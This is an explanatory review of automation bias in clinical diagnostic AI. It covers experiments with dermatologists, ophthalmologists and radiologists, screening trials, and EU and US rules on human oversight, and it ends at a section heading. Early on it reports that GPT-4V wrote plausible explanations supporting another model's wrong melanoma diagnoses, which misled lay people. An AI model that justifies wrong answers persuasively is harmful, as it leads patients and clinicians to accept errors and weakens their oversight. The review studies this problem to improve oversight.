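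A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, then generated an explanation for it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. In one case the image model classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. This observation was plausible and asymmetry is a recognized warning sign, so a lay person had no obvious reason to doubt the conclusion. Xu and colleagues also found that lay people were readily persuaded by written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

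The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. Columbia University reported from this study that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to medical expertise acting as a "cognitive firewall".

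The evidence for that resilience is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases on their own and so had few correct answers for an AI to overturn. If they did equally well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy there could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, while lay people's could have fallen by far more. The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. The AI was right on about 79% of their cases, so copying its diagnosis every time would have more than doubled their score. Many apparently listed its answer second or third, because the correct disease was among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases.

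A similar problem affects the study's measure of who deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Most physicians saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. Someone with an unaided accuracy of 11.5% would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time without ever looking at the AI. Deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy in both experiments, but the definition alone would produce some of that link. Deferential participants were also about 7 percentage points more common among the 320 medical students who did the same task than among physicians, and the definition could explain part of that difference.

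Physicians gained the least from written explanations, 17.7 points compared with about 26 when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence, though that difference could be due to chance. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. This may matter more than a small change in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test or ask a dermatologist.

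Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half answered before seeing it, and the other half saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first, and Columbia University presents this as a weak point in the physicians' firewall. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to three or four people.

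Explanations may work better if the doctor can check the features that produced the diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), researchers built a system that diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two recognized signs, then names the signs and outlines them on the image. They tested 116 clinicians first without AI, then with the diagnosis alone, and finally with the explanation too. The greater trust reported in the title would help with over-reliance only if it fell when the system was wrong. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, reports that explanations of this kind also made dermatologists more accurate. A dermatologist who can't see an outlined sign has a specific reason to reject the diagnosis, which GPT-4V's arguments for another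 model's answer do not reliably provide.

### Why ophthalmologists resist the remedies

Bach and colleagues observed and interviewed eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital to learn how they use the hospital's retinopathy software. The software puts a green, yellow or red border on each image according to how many lesions it finds. When all of a patient's images had green borders, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor remembered a large tumour in an image with a green border.

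The researchers then built a prototype with three remedies and showed it to six doctors. The software hid its borders until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. If she had found something abnormal, she had to write down her reasons before seeing the software's assessment. If the software had found something abnormal and she had not, it showed her what she might have missed.

Three of the six doctors thought their diagnoses could not become any more accurate. The other three expected an improvement but worried about the time. One of them said that with unlimited time "this would be the optimal way to do it". Patients wait at the hospital for their results, and the doctor has an hour to complete each screening. Each patient has ten images, so the green borders save about 100 seconds on a healthy patient, or 50 minutes over 30 such patients. Hiding the borders removes that saving, although the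 doctors thought both the software and the remedies were more valuable in complex cases.

The doctors liked written reasons least, because they already record abnormal findings in the patient's file. Four of the six thought the warning about a possible missed finding would be the most helpful. It appears only when the software has found something that the doctor has not, so it adds no work in most cases. It can't lead her to drop a correct finding, although it could lead her to accept a false one. Some doctors still disliked having software check their work, and one, who thought little of its accuracy, compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive.

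These are opinions about a prototype, and Bach and colleagues did not measure whether it improved diagnoses. They suggest using such remedies occasionally instead of for every patient. This would be less of a burden and might keep doctors alert, but anchoring would return whenever the remedy was off.

### Comparing the remedies

If a program errs in 5% of cases, the figures from the veterinary radiologists imply that answering first would lower accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points, and those from the meal experiment imply that forcing functions would lower it by nearly 4. Both calculations count all errors equally. A hospital might still accept more errors in total if the remedy prevented the most dangerous ones, or if it wanted an independent human reading of every case.

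A remedy used only when the AI is most likely to mislead, or the doctor is most likely to have missed something, should lose less of the AI's good advice. Showing the AI's uncertainty and warning of a possible miss are both targeted in this way, but the evidence for them comes from lay participants and from doctors' opinions.

| Remedy | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Time cost | Tested on clinicians? |
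|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing an image-reading AI (Fogliato and colleagues) | Slightly less: accuracy 66% instead of 62% when the AI was wrong | Slightly more: accuracy 94% instead of 96% when it was right | No clear difference | Yes, 19 veterinary radiologists |
| Answering before seeing a language model (Everett and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case | Yes, 70 physicians |
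| More time for every case (Rastogi and colleagues) | Less: 33% instead of 52% of planted errors | No clear change | 15 seconds per case | No; pathologists took part in a separate countdown experiment |
| More time when the AI is unsure, with its confidence shown (Rastogi and colleagues) | Less: accuracy 44% instead of 36% on the AI's unsure mistakes | No clear change | None in total | No |
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less: 48% instead of 64% | More: accuracy about 67% instead of 72% when the AI was right | 30 seconds in one version, an extra step in the others | Not in this experiment; others tested answering first |
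| Written explanations (Xu and colleagues) | More among lay people; no clear change among physicians | Less among lay people; possibly more among physicians | Reading time | Yes, 153 physicians |
| Warning of a possible miss (Bach and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Only when the AI finds something the doctor has not | Opinions of six ophthalmologists only |

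## Evidence from AI in clinical use

Most of the experiments so far used test cases, so no patient depended on the answers. Clinical trials and hospital records can show whether doctors also follow software's mistakes with real patients. Mammography has the longest record, because American radiologists were using software to mark suspicious areas long before the current generation of AI.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

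Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks possible abnormalities on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that its use grew after Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. CAD cost over $400 million a year.

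The early evidence for CAD came from laboratory tests of how often it marked known cancers on selected mammograms. These tests show little about how a radiologist will cope with its false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, and that the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

In 2007, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues published the first large study of CAD's effect in practice. According to NEJM Clinician, they followed 222,135 women at 43 clinics, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies increased by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. According to Diagnostic Imaging, most radiologists who responded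 rejected the findings, although prominent critics of the study agreed that misuse of the software was a worry.

Such early studies were limited because radiologists were still learning to use CAD and many clinics still used film. Lehman and colleagues therefore analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The data showed neither the extra false alarms that Fenton's team had found nor any benefit from CAD.

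One of their comparisons looks more like over-reliance. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. But these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include about 230 cancers, so the gap amounts to about 15 missed cancers. The radiologists also used CAD at some clinics but not others, and the clinics may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues rightly advise caution about this result.

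### Cancers that the software left unmarked

To find out whether mistakes by computer-aided detection (CAD) caused readers to miss cancers, researchers had to look separately at the cancers CAD failed to mark. A British trial with 50 readers had found no net effect of CAD on detection, but it included only about 16 such cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by leaving the mammogram unmarked or by marking the wrong place. A commercial product had made these mistakes, but the researchers selected cases so that mistakes were far more common than usual.

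Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the cases with CAD and, on average, recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This surprised Alberdi and colleagues, who recruited 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD, to check whether the cases were simply hard. The second group detected significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers CAD had missed.

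The researchers could not assign readers at random because they had not planned the second group from the start. But differences in qualification don't obviously explain the result, since more of the readers with CAD were radiologists (12 of 20, compared with six of the 19 without it). A more serious limit is that the readers had reason to expect better software. CAD had missed about 30% of the cancers in the earlier trial and missed two thirds here, and the researchers had tried to disguise the change. The experiment is good evidence that a missing mark can cause an omission error, but it can't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

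Readers were told to look at the films before the CAD output, but they were not asked to record an answer first. Looking first evidently gave them little protection.

Alberdi later told AuntMinnieEurope that "the computer was biasing people's decisions". A reanalysis of the earlier trial had also found that CAD helped in some situations and did harm in others, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. These effects had averaged out to zero. *The message matters* summarizes later experiments that found the same pattern. A correct mark reduces misses, but people miss a cancer more often when the software fails to mark it than when they have no software.

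### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, two radiologists read each mammogram that received the AI's top score, and one radiologist read each of the others. Radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's marks on high-scoring mammograms.

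Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not bring the extra false alarms that followed CAD in Fenton's study. Sánchez reports that in an earlier analysis of the trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44.2%.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because a program could find many harmless tumours and still miss the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of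 20% or more, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from additional cancers found at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers detected at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, the other 1.2 would not have been diagnosed within the follow-up period. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused illness, which would make them overdiagnoses. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

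Even so, MASAI's results are much better than those American radiologists got with CAD, and they come from a randomised trial. A health service choosing between the trial's two screening methods has good reason to prefer the one with AI.

### Why better screening does not show that readers catch the AI's errors

MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI performed together. They could reach the same overall sensitivity whether the radiologists corrected the AI's misses or seldom noticed them. Suppose 100 women have cancer, the AI marks 85 of the cancers and misses 15, and two unaided radiologists would find 74. These numbers are invented, but the totals are close to MASAI's.

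| Who reads | Found among the 85 marked | Found among the 15 missed by AI | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Attentive readers with AI | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Reassured readers with AI | 78 | 2 | 80 |

The reassured readers find 14 additional cancers because of the AI's marks but miss eight that unaided radiologists would have found. A trial that counts only the total number of cancers found can't distinguish these readers from the attentive ones.

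The difference would matter if the AI program got worse, for instance after a clinic bought a new scanner. Suppose the program began to miss 30 of the 100 cancers, and readers still found the same share of marked and unmarked cancers. The attentive readers would then find about 78 cancers, while the reassured readers would find about 68, fewer than two radiologists would find without AI. A screening programme could not tell from its past results which outcome to expect.

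MASAI changed both the software and the number of readers. If the only radiologist missed a cancer that got a low score, she may have trusted the score or made an ordinary mistake that a second reader would have caught. The trial's overall results can't show which happened. They do give some evidence about false alarms, because specificity would have fallen if radiologists had recalled many more healthy women on the software's advice.

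### A chatbot that interviews patients before the doctor

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, at two hospitals in western China. The researchers looked directly for signs that doctors copied the chatbot's answers. Patients talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist. It wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

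The researchers' classifier could not tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, even though one might expect copying under these conditions. The researchers also found no significant difference in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They consider this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

This is much weaker evidence that doctors resisted the chatbot's mistakes, because a classifier relies on patterns that recur across many notes. If the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have written anyway, copying it would leave no pattern, and errors copied for one patient in 50 would leave hardly any.

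A second analysis compared the chatbot's reports with the notes of doctors who had received them. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor's notes were blank. So when doctors wrote down a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. Sixty-three of the 111 specialists also named the chatbot's diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, which suggests that they were using them.

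Such close agreement could arise because the chatbot was accurate, because doctors deferred to it, or both. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having every patient talk to the chatbot and withholding half of the reports from doctors. Agreement between the withheld reports and the doctors' notes would then have shown how often the chatbot and doctors reached the same diagnosis independently. Cusacovich and colleagues did this on a small scale with their voice assistant in Madrid.

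### Certified software without a gain in accuracy

Regulatory approval of a diagnostic program does not settle whether doctors will diagnose better with it. Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, received the CE mark in March 2025, which allows its makers to sell it for medical use in the European Union. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested it in the ALLIANCE trial, which they posted in August 2026. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half of the doctors used the software and half used their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

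Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports doctors' accuracy before and after they consulted either AI software or their usual resources. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual resources. A study that tested only the software group would have reported an 11-point gain from the software, even though the usual resources raised accuracy about as much. Doctors using the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the other group.

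The software alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors who used it. Knitza's team found signs of substantial over-reliance in an exploratory analysis. The matching averages are consistent with doctors adopting the software's answers but don't prove that they did, because the doctors and the software could have been right on different cases. The study also used only three cases, all rare or difficult diseases, so one case on which the software did unusually badly could decide the result.

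The doctors with the software became more confident than their accuracy justified. Their average confidence rose by 18 points, from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose by 11 points. The doctors who used ordinary resources were overconfident too.

The trial used a product that hospitals can buy, but it didn't involve patients. A doctor with a real patient could have asked more questions or ordered a blood test, so the trial only partly reproduced clinical conditions.

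### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who works with AI for years may become worse at the task without it. The evidence most often cited comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The main measure of a doctor's quality is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI that marks suspicious tissue on the live video raises this rate. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

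Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Sánchez classes this as a signal that needs confirmation, because a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. The two periods involved different patients, and once a clinic has AI, someone decides who is examined without it. If staff tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the detection rate among the others would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Clinics may also have become busier or changed in some other way. A comparison with clinics that had not introduced AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

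Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Doctors used to a program that marks adenomas may search less carefully when it is off, and might recover within days if reminded to search carefully. If they had lost the ability to recognize adenomas, regaining it would take much longer. To distinguish the two, researchers could test the same doctors on recorded videos before the AI is introduced and again later, with a warning that no marks will appear.

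American mammography offers a little evidence that heavy use of computer-aided detection (CAD) does not badly damage radiologists' skills. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD typically used it for more than nine mammograms in ten, yet they detected 89.6% of cancers when they worked without it. However, CAD was a weaker program, and it made so many false marks that radiologists had to keep making their own judgements.

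The loss could be worth accepting for patients. If AI raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, and using it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a clinic that uses AI in more than about 40% of examinations finds more adenomas overall. This assumes that the Polish figure is accurate and that the gains in the trials last.

Doctors disagree about how much lost skill matters. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can deal with many complications without opening it. Eric Poon of Duke Health is more concerned, and says of clinicians that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

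Chehade's example works because better technology removed the need for the old skill, but a doctor who checks a diagnostic program's answer still needs to be able to reach her own. If she can no longer recognize a subtle cancer, she can't tell that the program has missed one. Hospitals that expect doctors to catch AI errors therefore can't treat unaided diagnosis as obsolete, even if doctors seldom use it. Young doctors who train with AI from the start may never learn to diagnose without it, and the Polish study did not address them.

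### Finding out what the doctor would have decided

Hospitals collect large amounts of data on diagnostic AI, but their routine records seldom contain the doctor's judgement without it. A typical record holds the final report and perhaps the program's output. Suppose a program makes 100 errors and the final reports repeat 60 of them. The records would be the same whether the doctor would have made all 60 of those errors alone or only 20. In the first case the program caused none of the errors, but in the second it may have led her to misdiagnose 40 patients.

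Many errors also never enter the records. When neither the program nor the doctor detects disease, the patient usually has no further tests, so the hospital learns of a missed cancer only if it causes symptoms or a later examination finds it.

The most direct solution is to have doctors record an answer before they see the AI's. Lehman and colleagues call this sequential reading, and several clinical studies of CAD used it. Researchers can then see exactly which judgements changed. But a doctor's first answer may differ from the one she would have given working alone. She may be careless because a second look is coming, or unusually careful because researchers will see the answer. Committing to an answer also makes her less likely to change it, as the veterinary radiologists showed.

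The questions asked before and after doctors see the AI's output also have to match. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 Turkish emergency doctors whether an X-ray showed air around the lung, then showed them the AI's marks and asked whether they would order a CT scan. In 211 of the 339 readings where a doctor had missed a subtle case, the doctor said they would order a scan after the AI's alert. This useful result depended on recording the doctors' first answers. But 30% of all the paired answers contradicted each other. The apparent willingness to order scans also rose by 5.7 points for healthy patients, although the AI had marked none of their X-rays. The change of question probably explains at least some of that increase. Because every AI output was correct, the study couldn't show whether AI errors would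 mislead the doctors.

In a silent trial, the program analyses every patient in the background, and the hospital stores its answers without showing them to the doctors, who work as usual. The trial measures how often the program errs on the hospital's own patients and how often doctors make the same errors independently. It can't measure the program's influence on doctors, because they haven't seen its answers. To measure that, the hospital can then show the output for a random half of cases and hide it for the rest. If doctors make 60% of the program's errors when they see its output and 40% when they don't, seeing the output accounts for the 20-point difference.

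If a hospital can't withhold the AI's output, it can ask a second doctor to reread a sample of cases without seeing that output or the first doctor's report. This shows whether a competent reader could have found what the first doctor missed, but not what the first doctor would have concluded without the AI. If the second doctor saw the output, the AI's errors would bias the standard used to judge it. In the earlier screening example, the program missed five cancers in 10,000 mammograms, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include at most one of them. A better sample would include the earlier mammograms of all the women with interval cancers, mixed with those of healthy women.

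MASAI's control group, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI and found about 264 cancers, could supply some of this evidence. Running the AI on the stored mammograms would show how many of those cancers it would have given a low score. Because the trial assigned women at random, radiologists in the AI group should have found about as many low-scoring cancers if they were equally good at catching the program's misses. A shortfall would show the combined effect of reassurance from the low score and of having one reader instead of two. To separate these effects, a screening programme would have to assign low-scoring mammograms to single readers and show the score to only a random half of those readers.

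## Legal duties of human oversight, and whether doctors can meet them

European law treats doctors as a safeguard against a diagnostic program's mistakes, but few hospitals know how often their doctors catch those mistakes. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. A person overseeing a system monitors it and can disregard or override it.

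### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a mammography program, these are usually the manufacturer and the hospital. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to:

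- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

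Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The provision does not mention automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't say that a doctor must check every output, though it has such a rule for remote biometric identification, for example matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Because diagnosis has no such rule, a hospital could argue that the Act allows strict deferral, in which a program decides some cases alone, as long as people monitor its performance and can stop it. That argument is open to challenge because oversight must be in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy.

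### Which devices the Act covers, and when

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how the AI Act fits with the EU's medical device rules. Those rules require an independent organization, called a notified body, to assess many devices before sale. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of the guidance, says most AI devices that need this assessment are high-risk systems under the Act.

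As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to these devices. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and the National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a manufacturer following an official harmonised standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covered quality management, so manufacturers still have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

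Many programs will remain exempt from the oversight rules after August 2028. The rules will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a private clinic could buy an unchanged mammography program in 2029, and neither the clinic nor the manufacturer would have to meet the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and this deadline would cover systems intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

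The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will relax the Act's requirements because product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission can relax Article 14 but not Article 26, so manufacturers of some devices could end up with lighter oversight duties while hospitals keep theirs in full.

Hospitals that use AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the amendment they had to ensure it, but the law now states that they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

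### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it does not analyse medical images. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A program that analyses mammograms is therefore a device, even if clinicians can review how it reached its results. A program that suggests diagnoses from written notes might be exempt.

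In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA warned about automation bias. It said that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and that urgent decisions leave them too little time to consider other information. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on single answers. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

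The requirement for independent review applies to the software and does not oblige a clinician to review anything. A program can meet it by showing its reasons and sources, even if the doctor never reads them. Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that doctors who do read an AI's reasons can still be misled.

### Causes that the manufacturer cannot control

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examined how the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, to enable awareness of the bias. But psychological research also links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the working environment, most of which depend on the hospital.

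Suppose a radiologist has 300 minutes to read 100 scans. She needs five minutes to examine a scan thoroughly enough to reach her own diagnosis, and two minutes to look it over with the AI's answer on the screen. She has time to examine about 33 scans thoroughly and look over the other 67. If the AI is wrong on six scans and nothing shows which ones, on average only two of the six will get a thorough examination. An on-screen warning about automation bias doesn't give her any more time. The hospital could give her more by hiring another radiologist or assigning her fewer scans, but the manufacturer can do neither.

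Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together. If lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include measures against it, at least where the hospital controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but a hospital could reply that lawmakers named the bias in one article and left it out of the other.

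They also expect some providers to treat the awareness duty as a mere notification requirement, which a paragraph in the user manual could satisfy. That would be too little, in their view, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They recommend that the future standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that manufacturers, and ideally hospitals, have to keep up with the evidence on what reduces it.

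Measures against automation bias can also go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could protect itself by designing a system that encourages users to reject its output. The hospital and its patients would then bear the consequences when users rejected correct advice. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if this leads to some human mistakes.

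### Four conditions and a full worklist

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective but doesn't define effectiveness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, which a person can do if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A radiologist with a full worklist may fall short on any of the four.

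Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or the effects of what it does. A radiologist who signs the report has this power over the diagnosis, because she can replace category 2 with category 4. She has much less power over a program that sorts the queue. If it wrongly puts an urgent scan at the bottom, she can't correct the mistake until she reaches the scan, and by then the delay may have harmed the patient. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

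Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough to recognize a risk and know what to do about it. The radiologist needs time to study the image and must know where the program tends to fail. Seeing the program's answer first can also anchor her own reading. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14's list covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The input matters a great deal in radiology, because a doctor who knows that the program never saw the patient's history or earlier scans has a specific reason to doubt some of its answers.

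Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight fails if the work is so uneventful that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist reading 100 cleared mammograms a day would come across a cancer that the program had missed about once every 18 working days, so telling her to concentrate harder is unlikely to be enough.

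An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Most radiologists want to protect their patients, but they also have to finish the worklist. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for people who both make decisions with an AI system and are responsible for overseeing it. Accountability may make a radiologist more attentive, because she has to justify her decisions, but it can also make agreeing with the program the easier choice if she has to file a report only when she overrides it.

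Article 14's list corresponds fairly well to the first three conditions. It has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, although a hospital influences these through its targets and paperwork. The framework is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. A hospital can use it to help find weak points in its oversight, but not to determine whether its doctors catch errors.

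### Measuring whether oversight works

A hospital can easily document its doctors' awareness of automation bias by keeping certificates from a training course. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had all been trained to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed recommendations still misled them. A doctor may know that she tends to over-rely on a program without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

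Awareness is also hard to prove or disprove in court, because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias could serve as evidence that a provider or hospital had failed in its duty. But a court usually examines one decision or a few, and many are needed to establish a psychological bias. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could review what the doctors were told and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps can show that a doctor had no time to examine an image, but if she spent three minutes on it, they can't show that she reached her own judgement.

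A more direct measure of oversight needs both the share of the AI's errors that doctors reverse and the share of its correct outputs that they overturn. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and is wrong on 50. The table compares the results of three hypothetical doctors with those of the program alone.

| Who reviews the output | Wrong outputs reversed | Right outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
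| Nobody | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 |
| A deferential doctor | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 950 (0.2%) | 42 |
| A discerning doctor | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 950 (1%) | 30 |
| A suspicious doctor | 40 of 50 (80%) | 57 of 950 (6%) | 67 |

An inspector who counted only how many of the program's errors each doctor corrected would rate the suspicious doctor highest, even though she ends up with more errors than the program makes alone. Counting overrides would be just as misleading, because she overrides the program most often.

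Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in this example. A doctor therefore reduces total errors only if the share of right outputs she overturns is less than a nineteenth of the share of wrong outputs she reverses. If she reverses 60% of the wrong outputs, the limit is about 3% of the right ones. With a better program that is wrong on only 1% of scans, the limit falls to 0.6%. As programs improve, doctors have to overturn a smaller share of right outputs for their oversight to reduce errors.

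Real doctors can be close to this limit. The veterinary radiologists who immediately saw the AI's output were right on 62% of the findings it got wrong and 96% of those it got right. If an AI got 60 of 1,000 findings wrong, radiologists with those accuracy rates would correct about 37 of those errors and introduce about 38 new ones. A hospital would still need to weight the errors by harm, because catching a missed cancer can justify several needless follow-up scans.

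To prove automation bias, a regulator would need to know what each doctor would have decided alone, but it can use these two shares without knowing that. However, both shares require reliable diagnoses and enough errors to count. With 50 errors, a measured reversal rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. One screening radiologist may not see 50 cancers that the program missed even over several years, so a hospital would have to pool its doctors' results or test the doctors on stored cases that the program got wrong.

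### How blame can encourage deference

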